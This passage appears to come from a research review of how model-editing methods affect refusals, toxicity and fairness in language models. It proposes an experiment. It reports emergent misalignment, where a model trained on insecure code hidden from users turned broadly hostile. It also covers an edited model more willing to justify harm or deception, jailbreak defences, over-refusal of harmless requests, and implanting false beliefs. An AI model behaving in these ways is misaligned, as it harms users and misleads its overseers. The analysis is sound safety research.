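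Editing can therefore make a working model less truthful, but this may be partly because CounterFact's edits are all false. An editor that raises the probability of 100 false statements might also raise the probability of other false ones. Running the same test with true edits would show whether false edits contribute to the loss of truthfulness.

The ToxiGen scores provide very little information. Many broken models scored either 43.3 or 56.7, which add up to 100, as they would if each model gave every sentence the same label. All four unedited models scored below 56.7, so a model that never distinguishes toxic sentences from harmless ones can beat all of them. The scores may also contain an error, because nearly all are multiples of 1/817. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, but Li and colleagues list 940 test sentences for ToxiGen.

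Li and colleagues attributed the rise in many scores at 100 edits to severe damage to the model's knowledge. The data support this for ROME, which raised TruthfulQA scores between 50 and 100 edits on all four models. On Llama 2 chat, the score rose from 25.0 to 29.7 while the MMLU score fell from 27.0 to nearly zero. With MEMIT, TruthfulQA scores fell over the same range on all four models, so editing does not always raise them.

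PMET's scores on the base version of Llama 2 also appear to rise, but up to 100 edits they match ROME's almost digit for digit. Two different editors are very unlikely to match this closely, particularly since the PMET model still scored 45.9 on MMLU after 100 edits, while the ROME model scored close to zero. A copying error seems the best explanation, so these PMET scores are not independent evidence.

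MEND kept both safety scores almost constant through 1,000 edits. Its KL penalty may be the reason, but the scores may also have stayed constant because many of the edits failed. The safety results do not report how many edits worked, and MEND's edits had failed in Meng and colleagues' larger test.

There is no evidence that parameter-preserving editors weaken safety. Li and colleagues don't report safety scores for SERAC or GRACE, but they report that GRACE reduced Llama 2's MMLU score from 45.9 to 24.0 after 50 edits and to zero after 100. If that is right, GRACE would probably disrupt refusals too. However, Wang and colleagues found that GRACE left all unrelated answers unchanged after 1,000 edits on a model of the same size and family. GRACE could reduce the MMLU score to zero only if its entries fired on almost every question, which suggests a badly chosen radius or a software fault.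 At least one of Li and colleagues' GRACE scores must be a misprint, because it shows the model solving 88.6 percent of arithmetic problems after 20 edits, up from 14.4 percent before editing.

### Refusals after AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan ran XSTest on four models after every 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. They checked whether each model refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, and combined the results into one F1 score.

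| Edits | LLaMA3 8B | GPT-J | GPT2-XL | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4,000 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6,000 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A score of 0.33 probably means that the software put every response in the same category. Suppose half the prompts are harmful and the software counts every response as a refusal. Half of those refusals are correct and the software misses none of the harmful prompts, so the F1 for refusals is $2\times0.5\times1/(0.5+1)\approx0.67$. The F1 for answers is zero, so the average is 0.33. Counting every response as an answer gives the same result.

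The fall to 0.33 could therefore mean that LLaMA3 complied with every harmful request, refused every harmless one, or wrote text that the software could not interpret. The last seems most likely to explain at least part of the fall, because Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text.

Other abilities of LLaMA3 were failing at about the same time. Between 5,000 and 6,000 edits, its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from 0.61 to 0.15, but it still scored 0.72 on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, down from 0.86. Refusals might be more fragile than this ability to judge sentiment, or they might be harder to score once the text becomes incoherent.

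Suresh and Hariharan describe LLaMA3's XSTest performance as stable until about 5,000 edits, but the score fell from 0.84 to 0.70 over the first 3,000, while MMLU hardly changed. We would expect this pattern if AlphaEdit's Wikipedia sample protected ordinary knowledge better than refusals. But the XSTest score then returned to 0.84, and it is not obvious how further edits to unrelated facts could repair refusals, so the drop may have been noise. Repeating the run would help settle this.

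The other three models add little evidence. GPT-J and GPT2-XL are plain text predictors that never learned to refuse, and Llama 3.2 3B also scored only slightly above 0.33 before editing. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that this kind of behavior may be less sensitive to editing than knowledge is, because all the models ended at a similar score. But a model that gives the same response to everything would also get that score, and three of the models scored barely higher before editing.

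It is also unclear whether the LLaMA3 model was the base or the Instruct version. Its initial score of 0.84 suggests Instruct, since a base model rarely refuses. In other tests, Suresh and Hariharan noticed that instruction-tuned models often cut their answers short, possibly because the prompts lacked the usual chat markers. If the XSTest prompts also lacked them, the scores may not reflect how the model would respond to a user.

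No other editor was tested on XSTest alongside AlphaEdit, so the results cannot show whether null-space projection protects refusals better than MEMIT's preservation term does, or whether it protects them at all.

### Side effects in free text

Both of these studies used tests designed for a known kind of harm. Pope and colleagues instead built an automated search for any difference between an original model and a modified one. For their test of knowledge editing, they made ten ROME edits in a row to the base version of Llama 3 8B. The facts came from ZsRE, and one concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania.

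The search has five steps:

1. Both models write short answers to the same prompts, which the researchers sort into 200 groups of related prompts.
2. For each group, GPT-5 reads a sample of answers from each model, typically 20, and proposes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.
3. A second language model reads the hypothesis and one new answer, without being told which model wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. It does this for 200 answers per hypothesis.
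4. A statistical test keeps the hypotheses whose ratings separate the two models, after a correction for the number of hypotheses.
5. GPT-5 summarizes the themes that recur in the remaining hypotheses.

The prompts came from three collections. Persona contains statements about personality and values, and the models had to say whether they would make each one. TruthfulQA contains questions about misconceptions. BOLD contains the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about professions, gender, race, religion and politics, which the models completed.

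The table shows averages over three runs. AUC is the probability that the second language model rates an answer from the original model higher than one from the edited model, so 0.5 is chance. The last column shows the results for each hypothesis on prompts from other groups.

| Prompts | Hypotheses tested | Hypotheses kept | AUC | AUC on other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 135 | 41.0 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
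| BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Ten edits produced detectable differences in almost half of the 200 groups. Most obviously, the edited model often ignored the prompt and wrote about politics or human rights in Albania, Belarus or the USSR. When given BOLD's prompts about entertainers, it routinely turned the entertainers into political figures, often with ties to Albania or the USSR. It also tended to turn prompts into assessments with rating scales or diagnostic labels. Pope and colleagues think this may come from the question format of the edits.

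The third theme is the most relevant to safety. The edited model endorsed dominance and maximizing utility more often, and it was more willing to justify harm or deception, even though none of the ten facts was about ethics. The usual yes-or-no version of the Persona test had not detected these changes.

Two results give good reason to trust the method in general. When Pope and colleagues secretly gave a model one of 36 personas through its instructions, the search identified the persona in every run. The search also found no differences on Persona prompts between Llama 2 7B and a version trained to forget Harry Potter, so it doesn't report a difference for every modified model.

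The evidence for ethical drift is weaker than the evidence for topic drift. Pope and colleagues tested the hypotheses statistically but not the themes. A hypothesis often combines several differences, and it can pass the test even if only one of them is real. For example, a hypothesis that mentions both Albanian politics and a willingness to deceive could pass just because the second language model detects the Albanian politics. To isolate the ethical change, the researchers could remove answers with obvious topic drift and have people rate the rest for willingness to justify harm.

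The effect on any single answer was also modest. The second language model's AUC of 0.63 means that it ranks a pair of Persona answers correctly only 63 percent of the time. The search is based on typical answers, so it could miss a rare but dangerous one.

The experiment used only one set of ten facts and one editor with only a soft constraint. Another ten facts might cause different or less drift. The base version of Llama 3 8B also has no trained refusals to lose. The result still gives reason to doubt the usual tests, because Li and colleagues found that Llama 2's scores hardly changed after the same number of ROME edits. Its MMLU score went from 45.9 to 45.7 and its TruthfulQA score from 25.2 to 24.9.

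### Facts about people from different groups

Specificity weights every damaged fact equally. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the damage falls more heavily on some groups of people. Its dataset, SeeSaw-CF, contains 3,516 edits to a person's field of work, citizenship, gender, place of birth or native language, along with 734,620 prompts for short completions and 27,010 for longer text. The race, region of origin and gender of the people in the prompts come from Wikidata.

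The study applied three editors to GPT-J: constrained fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT. It also applied MEMIT to the base and instruction-following versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The paper uses the word "constrained" only for fine-tuning, which follows Zhu and colleagues' method of limiting the change to each weight. But all three editors have some kind of constraint, since MEND's training normally includes its KL penalty and MEMIT's formula includes its preservation term. None of these constraints refers to groups of people, and the study can't show whether they reduce bias because it has no unconstrained editor for comparison.

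The first test concerns people other than the one in the edit. Suppose an edit changes the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes's native language from Dutch to English. The test then uses people whose native language really is English, such as Barack Obama, and computes

$$D=\big[p'(\text{English})-p'(\text{Dutch})\big]-\big[p(\text{English})-p(\text{Dutch})\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability before the edit and $p'$ the probability after it. A negative $D$ means that the model has become less confident in the correct answer. The table shows average values for GPT-J:

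| Edited property | Editor | Black | East Asian | Jewish | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Citizenship | MEND | −0.10 | −0.22 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Citizenship | MEMIT | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Place of birth | Fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Place of birth | MEND | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Place of birth | MEMIT | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
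| Gender | Fine-tuning | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Gender | MEND | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Gender | MEMIT | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The clearest difference between groups came from citizenship edits with MEND. Confidence fell by 0.22 for East Asian people and 0.10 for Black people, but by only 0.03 for white people. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the model had learned facts about North Americans more firmly from its training data. Their citizenship data includes only six Asian and two African countries, against 77 in Europe, so the result may depend on a few countries. For place of birth, fine-tuning and MEND reduced confidence at least as much for white people as for Black people.

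The gender results illustrate a serious limitation of $D$. When an edit changes a man's gender to female, the test uses only women. An editor that damages the model by making it call everyone female will therefore raise $D$, which looks like an improvement. This probably happened with MEND, whose score of about 0.9 means that the model's preference for the new gender increased enormously.

The paper's conclusion about gender is also hard to reconcile with its tables. Halevy and colleagues write that gender edits significantly reduced the model's confidence in the genders of Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and African people, but for GPT-J, the scores by race are positive with all three editors. The scores by region after MEMIT edits appear in two tables, positive in one and negative in the other. One table must have the wrong signs, and this may have affected the conclusion.

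MEMIT had very small effects on the other four models. The largest statistically significant drop for any racial, regional or gender group was 0.014, for the birthplaces of Jewish people in Mistral Instruct. With so many prompts, even a negligible change can be statistically significant. The effects also differed little between men and women. MEND's citizenship edits to GPT-J lowered confidence by 0.10 for men and 0.08 for women.

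### Other facts about the edited person

The second test in SeeSaw-CF asks about a different property of the same person. Someone's gender should have no effect on the model's answer about their field of work, for instance. The table shows how often GPT-J gave the correct answer, in percent:

| Edited property | Question about | Before editing | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
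| Gender | Field of work | 24 | 17 | 2 | 7 |
| Place of birth | Field of work | 22 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| Citizenship | Field of work | 18 | 20 | 8 | 13 |
| Field of work | Citizenship | 28 | 27 | 11 | 20 |

In GPT-J, gender edits did the most damage, and with MEND they left almost none of the answers about work correct. MEMIT had an even larger effect on some other models. Gender edits lowered accuracy on field of work by 32 points in Llama 2, 31 in Mistral and 33 in Mistral Instruct, but by only 6 in Llama 2 chat. Instruction training does not explain the smaller drop in Llama 2 chat, since Mistral Instruct also had it and lost about as much accuracy as Mistral.

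Editors often damage other facts about the edited person, so these losses alone don't show that the models connect gender with profession. In GPT-J, Llama 2 chat and Mistral Instruct, MEMIT's gender edits harmed answers about work more than its birthplace or citizenship edits did. But in Llama 2, birthplace edits did the most harm (38 points), and in Mistral, citizenship edits did (34 points). The results also don't show whether the new answers were stereotyped, because accuracy only measures whether an answer was right. A list of the professions that the edited models gave to people whose gender had been changed to female would show this directly.

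In the third test, which used longer text, three annotators in the United States read 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. They scored each pair on seven flaws, including sexism, racism and xenophobia, giving 1 if the flaw was more present after the edit, −1 if it was more present before, and 0 if there was no difference. Halevy and colleagues limited this test to MEMIT because fine-tuning often failed to make the edit and MEND often produced incoherent text.

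After gender edits, the average score for sexism was 0.51, by far the largest effect. After citizenship edits, xenophobia scored 0.17, and religious content, racism and classism also rose significantly. Edits to field of work had no significant effect on any flaw. After an edit changed a person's gender to female, the model often described that person as an animal or object. One description began "Arthur Leonard Schawlow is a female cat". When an edit made the mathematician Michel Chasles stateless, the model wrote about the Holocaust.

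These texts are worse than the originals, but the comparison does not show that editing made the model more prejudiced. Most gender edits changed a man into a woman, and the annotators' definition of sexism covers negative or stereotyped statements about women, which are less likely to come up in a description of a man. Similarly, most citizenship edits replaced a European country with one in Asia, the Middle East or Africa. The edited GPT-J may have reproduced stereotypes about women and people from those regions that were already present in the original model. Comparing the edited descriptions with the original model's descriptions of real women and real citizens of those countries would show how much prejudice the editing added.

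Halevy and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to score 59,520 pairs of descriptions. Its scores showed a clear increase in xenophobia after MEMIT edits (0.19) but almost none in sexism (0.005). The sexism figure is not directly comparable with the annotators' figure, because it averages over edits to all properties, while theirs covers only gender edits. Fine-tuning increased xenophobia by only 0.06, though the increase may be small partly because some edits did not work.

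### Results by method

The edits in all four studies had no harmful purpose, but Li and colleagues note that someone could use an editor to put harmful information into a model with publicly available weights.

The table shows which effects the four studies measured for each editor. "Not checked" means none of the four has a result for that editor and effect, although other researchers may have tested them. The fairness column covers both facts about people from different groups and stereotyped text about them.

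| Editor | Refusals | Toxicity | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a weight bound | Not checked | Not checked | Less confidence in birthplaces for several groups; slightly more xenophobia (Halevy and colleagues) |
| KN | Not checked | ToxiGen scores of broken models (Li and colleagues) | Not checked |
| ROME | Not checked; a base model became more willing to justify harm (Pope and colleagues) | ToxiGen scores, no clear finding (Li and colleagues) | Not checked |
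| MEMIT | Not checked | ToxiGen scores, no clear finding (Li and colleagues) | Small changes in confidence by group; more sexist text after gender edits and more xenophobic text after citizenship edits (Halevy and colleagues) |
| PMET | Not checked | ToxiGen scores, partly unreliable (Li and colleagues) | Not checked |
| MEND | Not checked | ToxiGen scores almost constant (Li and colleagues) | Confidence in citizenship fell most for East Asian and Black people (Halevy and colleagues) |
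| AlphaEdit | XSTest score between 0.70 and 0.84 up to 5,000 edits on LLaMA3 8B, then 0.33 (Suresh and Hariharan) | Not checked | Not checked |
| BetaEdit, CrispEdit | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| SERAC, GRACE, WISE | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

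## Whether facts can be separated from dispositions

One explanation for refusals that survive editing is separate storage, meaning that the weights behind a model's factual answers differ from those behind dispositions such as refusing requests or treating groups a certain way. This explanation is easy to confuse with two other claims. The first is independent change, meaning that some change to the weights gives the model a new answer and leaves its dispositions as they were. The second is that editors should aim to change a fact without changing the rest of the model's behavior.

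A fact can be changed without changing a disposition even when both depend on the same weight, though storing them separately would make this easier. Suppose a memory has two weights and returns their dot product with a two-entry key. A fact has the key $(1,0)$ and a harmful request has the key $(0.8,0.6)$, so both outputs depend on the first weight. The smallest weight update that raises the fact's output by 1 is $(1,0)$, but it also raises the request's output by 0.8. The update $(1,-1.33)$ raises the fact's output by 1 and leaves the request's output unchanged. However, it is 1.67 times as long, and it changes the output for a third key, $(0,1)$, by $-1.33$, whereas the smallest update leaves that output unchanged.

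### What each type of editor can test

A successful edit at some layer does not show that the model stored the fact there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that many researchers confirm a location by editing it and checking that the model's behavior changes. This check alone does not show that edits work better where the evidence for a location is stronger, that the location is necessary, or that it is the best place to edit. When they compared causal tracing with edits at different layers, they found that tracing gave essentially no guidance about which layer to edit. Similarly, an edit that changes a model's refusals does not show that the tendency to refuse is stored at the edited layer.

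| Type of editor | Can it test separate storage? | Can it test independent change? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on outputs or weights (MEND, MEMIT, ENCORE) | No, because an edit may use any direction in the edited weights | Yes, on whatever prompts someone tests |
| Projection (AlphaEdit, BetaEdit, CrispEdit) | In part, because it shows whether new facts fit into directions that matter little for the preserved text | Yes, on whatever prompts someone tests |
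| Stored edits with a switch (SERAC, GRACE, WISE) | No | No, because the original weights never contain the new fact |

If SERAC's original model still refuses harmful requests after 10,000 edits, this shows only that the edits were kept outside that model. No editing method can test the claim about what should change, because what should change depends on what the new fact implies.

There is some evidence from AlphaEdit that a model's facts can be changed without changing its dispositions. Suresh and Hariharan found that LLaMA3 8B had the same XSTest score after 5,000 edits as before editing, even though the set AlphaEdit was meant to preserve contained no refusals. But this was one run, and the score dipped partway through. More evidence comes from researchers who do the reverse, changing a model's safety behavior while trying to preserve its abilities.

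### Safety training inside the null space

Safety training often makes a model worse at other tasks, a loss known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduces NSPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses AlphaEdit's projection to try to avoid this loss. The model writes several answers to each of about 11,000 prompts from a public safety dataset, a safety classifier scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. NSPO multiplies each weight gradient by a projector before applying it. The projector is computed from 1,000 examples of common-sense, math and coding tasks.

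The first three rows of the table give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, so lower is better. The other rows measure general ability.

| Test | Llama 3 8B Instruct, before | After NSPO | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, before | After NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| ALERT | 3.8 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
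| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| AlpacaEval (instruction following) | 96.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 |

This is good evidence that training can change refusals a lot without much effect on general ability. The projection seems to be responsible for this. When Niu and colleagues trained models with neither the projection nor a KL penalty, the models became safer but lost general ability. With the usual KL penalty instead of the projection, the models kept their general ability, but their safety improved much less.

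The paper also proves that a small enough step along the projected gradient does not make the safety objective worse. Write $g$ for the original gradient and $P$ for the projector. The two gradients never point in opposing directions, because

$$\langle g,\,gP\rangle=\|gP\|_F^2\ge 0$$

But the theorem still holds when $g$ lies entirely in protected directions, in which case $gP$ is zero and the model learns nothing. So the proof cannot show that safety and ability are separable, and evidence that they are has to come from the experiments.

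The experiments do show something about the keys. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over the words in the safety data,

$$g=\sum_t \delta_t k_t^{\top}$$

where $k_t$ is the key at word $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the error signal at the layer's output. After projection, only the parts of those keys that the general tasks barely use remain. Since NSPO still learned to refuse, the safety data must have such parts.

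That is encouraging for safety training but less so for fact editing, because an editor that protects only ordinary text can still write new facts along such directions. NSPO shows that safety can change without disturbing abilities, but not that facts can change without disturbing safety. It is unclear how much this matters for AlphaEdit, because its sample came from Wikipedia and it uses a different eigenvalue cutoff.

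The separation is also incomplete. When Niu and colleagues enlarged the general sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, general ability improved and safety got worse. If safety used entirely different directions, protecting more general text would cost nothing. Some of the cost could simply come from having fewer directions left, though. One way to check would be to compute the share of the safety gradient that survives projection and compare it with the share of directions left open:

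$$\frac{\|gP\|_F^2}{\|g\|_F^2}\quad\text{against}\quad\frac{\mathrm{rank}(P)}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. If 10,000 of 14,336 directions are open, a gradient pointing in a random direction would keep about 70 percent of its squared length. A safety gradient that kept 95 percent would mostly avoid the directions of general text, while one that kept 20 percent would overlap heavily with them.

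### Writing refusals with a fact editor

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA*, used MEMIT's formula to make models refuse more reliably. They wanted to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. EVA works in four steps:

1. Another language model picks out the word that carries the harmful intent, such as "hack".
2. EVA averages the keys for that word over several harmful sentences.
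3. A gradient search finds a value that makes the model answer "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." A KL penalty limits the change on harmless prompts.
4. MEMIT's update writes the key and value into the feed-forward weights, with a preservation term computed from Wikipedia.

The table shows the average success rate, in percent, of three kinds of attack on four datasets. For the "new attacks" column, Wang, Qiu and colleagues rebuilt the attacks against the edited model. MT-Bench scores a model's conversational answers out of 10.

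| Model | Attack success before | After EVA | New attacks after EVA | MT-Bench before | After EVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 82.1 | 6.8 | 11.2 | 6.77 | 6.84 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 23.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.89 | 6.31 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 86.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.93 | 7.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.79 | 7.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.4 | 1.2 | 11.3 | 8.82 | 8.48 |

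The safety gain is large and mostly held up against the rebuilt attacks. The paper describes the loss of general ability as minimal, but the MT-Bench score fell on four of the five models, by 0.34 to 0.58 points. The edited models may also refuse harmless questions, because EVA ties refusal to particular words. A model that has learned to refuse at the word "kill" might decline to explain how to kill a Python process. The general tests cover skills such as reading comprehension and summarization, so they would hardly detect this.

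EVA is evidence against the simplest version of separate storage, in which facts and refusals occupy different layers. It edits the layers that earlier researchers had chosen for facts, and changing those layers was enough to alter refusals. A fact editor therefore changes weights that can affect refusals, although by the argument in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this does not show that the models' original refusals came from those layers.

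Harmful requests may also share some internal structure. Editing for one category of harm, such as cybercrime, also lowered attack success in other categories, and at the edited layer, keys from different kinds of harmful request formed one cluster. But this comparison included only harmful requests. Showing that the cluster is specific to harm would require finding that the keys of similar harmless requests lie outside it.

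Attack success alone is weak evidence, as an experiment with a model that accepts images shows. EVA edits one part of the image as well as the harmful word. When the researchers chose that part at random, attack success on Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell from 51 percent to zero, but a general ability score also fell, from 56.9 to 10.4. When they chose the part that received the most attention from the harmful word, attack success again fell to zero, but the general score was 55.5. Refusals and abilities could change separately in this model, but only when the part of the image was chosen well.

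### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

The main evidence against separability comes from fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The trained model also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it did so about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did.

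In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and the broad change did not appear. The code was just as insecure, so the code itself cannot explain the change. The more likely cause is that the original examples implied that the assistant was willing to harm its users.

Later work produced emergent misalignment with methods closer to knowledge editing. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training on bad medical advice, which includes false factual claims. They also produced it with a single rank-one adapter, the same rank as a ROME edit, so a low-rank change does not guarantee a narrow effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers traced much of the broad change to a few internal features,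 including one associated with toxic characters. This suggests that some dispositions have a compact representation, but that narrow training can still affect it.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to factual edits. Betley and colleagues trained the model to behave badly in one area, and it then behaved badly in others, but an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball contains no bad behavior. The closest evidence for edits is suggestive but weak. Pope and colleagues reported a drift toward justifying harm after ten ROME edits.

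*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a model stores safe behavior separately. The researchers looked for a set of directions, in the weights or in the internal representations, that controls safety and little else, but did not find one. Directions that strengthened safe behavior also strengthened unsafe behavior, and harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping representations.

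This is hard to reconcile with a strong claim of separate storage, but it is compatible with NSPO. A method can find a weight change that improves safety and preserves ability even if the two share directions, just as the update $(1,-1.33)$ changed the fact and left the request unaffected. It does make refusals harder for an editor to protect. If no small set of directions controls refusals, an editor can't protect them by blocking a few directions and has to use examples of the prompts that produce them.

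### How deeply a model believes an edited fact

Refusals could also survive because the edits are shallow. If edited models comply only superficially, we would expect little else about them to change, whether or not they store facts separately from dispositions.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured depth of belief in false facts given to a model through a persuasive system prompt, AlphaEdit or synthetic document fine-tuning. The last method trains the model on tens of thousands of invented articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat the fact as true. The researchers tested 24 false facts, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and usually implanted one at a time.

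One of the facts was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. A model that deeply believes this should do more than repeat the number:

- It should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, and take the higher temperature into account when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
- It should keep the belief when told that its training included something false, or when another model argues against it for four turns.
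- Its internal representation of the claim should resemble those of true statements. The researchers checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones.

AlphaEdit did poorly overall, often implanting one part or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. Models given the system prompt used the fact in related tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. Synthetic documents usually produced beliefs that passed all of these tests, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

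The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which changes one object in one short statement. Each fact in this study was a description several paragraphs long, which the researchers had to split into separate sentences for AlphaEdit. But the result fits the low success rates of edited models when they have to write full answers. So it is quite possible that AlphaEdit's edits left LLaMA3's refusals intact partly because they changed so little of its reasoning.

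Limiting the rank of an update doesn't limit how deeply a model can come to believe a fact. When Slocum and colleagues trained only a rank-one adapter on the documents, the model's beliefs were weak after one pass through them but strong after ten.

Deeper beliefs can have side effects. When the researchers left out a marker at the start of each document and did not mix in ordinary web pages, the model tended to mention the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. Shallow edits can have side effects too. Pope and colleagues' edited model showed broad topic drift, but this was hardly a sign that it held a deep belief about Albania.

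Slocum and colleagues do not include refusals or fairness in their measures of edit depth, and they leave beliefs about values to later work. Their results make it plausible that refusals survive because the edits are shallow, but the study does not test this.

### When a new fact should change conduct

Even if facts could be perfectly separated from dispositions, an edit should not aim to leave all of a model's behavior unchanged. Suppose a model treats a common sleeping pill as practically harmless, and new research shows that a moderate overdose can stop a person's breathing. A good edit should change the model's behavior well beyond its answers to direct questions about the pill.

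| Request | Before the edit | After a good edit |
|---|---|---|
| "Is an extra tablet dangerous?" | Says no | Says yes and explains the risk |
| "Plan a bedtime routine for my father" | Suggests the pill | Suggests something safer |
| "I took three tablets last night. What should I do?" | Reassures the user | Urges the user to get medical help |
| "How many tablets would make my roommate pass out?" | Answers that the pill is mild | Refuses |
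| A request for help with building a bomb | Refuses | Refuses |

The new refusal in the fourth row is not a side effect. A simple rule shows why. Suppose the model refuses whenever

$$p\,h>t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the user intends harm, $h$ is the harm the answer could do, and $t$ is a threshold. For the roommate question, let $p=0.05$ and $t=1$. If the edit raises $h$ from 1 to 40, the product rises from 0.05 to 2 and the model should start to refuse. For the user who took three tablets, $p$ might be 0.001. The product is then only 0.04 after the edit, so the model should still answer. The edit has changed one input to the rule, while the rule itself, which is the disposition, has stayed the same.

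The same reasoning applies to fairness. If the pill is much more dangerous for people over 70, the model should warn older users more strongly. A test that counted every difference between age groups as bias would penalize the correct answer. But the edit should not make the model more likely to describe older people as forgetful.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, treat model editing as a question of rational belief revision, or how someone should update their beliefs when they learn something new. One of their twelve open problems is that people want to be able to make any edit, but some edits have many unknown consequences. They also note that editing datasets commonly include imprecise claims, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", whose implications are hard to work out. To get a clear standard, they built a partly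 artificial dataset in which an idealized Bayesian reasoner supplies the correct probabilities after each edit.

A Bayesian reasoner can say how dangerous the pill probably is, but not how much danger justifies a refusal. Someone still has to choose $t$. For an existing assistant, one practical option is to take the rule from the original model. The earlier comparison with an unedited model that has the new fact, $c$, in its prompt could then serve as the penalty on an edit:

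$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid c,x)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The usual KL penalty compares the edited model with the original model without $c$, so it would push the edited model to keep recommending the pill. This version compares it with the original model when that model has been told about the danger. On unrelated requests, $c$ should make little difference, so the two penalties should be nearly the same. However, the reference can be wrong. Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandoned prompted facts when challenged.

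### An experiment to distinguish the explanations

No study described here has measured both depth of belief and refusals in the same edited models. An experiment that did would need to vary the depth of an edit without changing how well it works on direct questions. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest a way to do this. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and found that making the documents more varied hardly changed answers to direct questions, but made the models much more likely to use the fact in related reasoning. Researchers could therefore train some copies of an instruction-following model on paraphrases of a fact and others on varied documents.

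For both kinds of training, they would project the gradients as in NSPO, using one of three preserved sets:

- General text only.
- General text plus harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and the original model's replies.
- General text plus enough unrelated text, such as poetry or legal documents, to block as many directions as the safety prompts do.

The experiment needs the set with unrelated text because blocking more directions weakens any edit. Without it, safety prompts could seem to protect refusals merely because the model learned the new facts less well. For the same reason, the researchers should compare models that have learned the facts equally deeply, as measured by tasks like the smart oven, even if some take longer to get there. They would also train a model on similar documents with no new facts, since fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself.

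Some of the facts should be unrelated to safety, such as an athlete's sport, and others should be related to it, such as the danger of a pill. Half should be true, so that the effects of editing in false facts aren't mistaken for effects of editing in general. The harmful requests used for testing should come from categories that aren't in the preserved set.

For facts unrelated to safety, the explanations predict different results:

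| Explanation | Deep edits, general text preserved | Deep edits, safety prompts also preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Separate storage | Refusals and fairness stay the same | No further benefit, and no more cost to the edits than from unrelated text |
| Shared storage, but independent change is possible | Refusals or fairness change | Refusals recover, even on new categories of harm |
| No independent change | Refusals or fairness change | The changes remain, or the model can no longer learn the facts as deeply |

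Refusals may have survived knowledge editing so far only because the edits were shallow. If so, training on varied documents about a new fact will weaken refusals and training on paraphrases of the fact will not, even when both preserve the model's behavior on general text. If refusals survive both kinds of training, shallowness is not the reason. When the new fact is about safety, the right comparison is the original model with the fact in its prompt, because the fact would make some new refusals correct.

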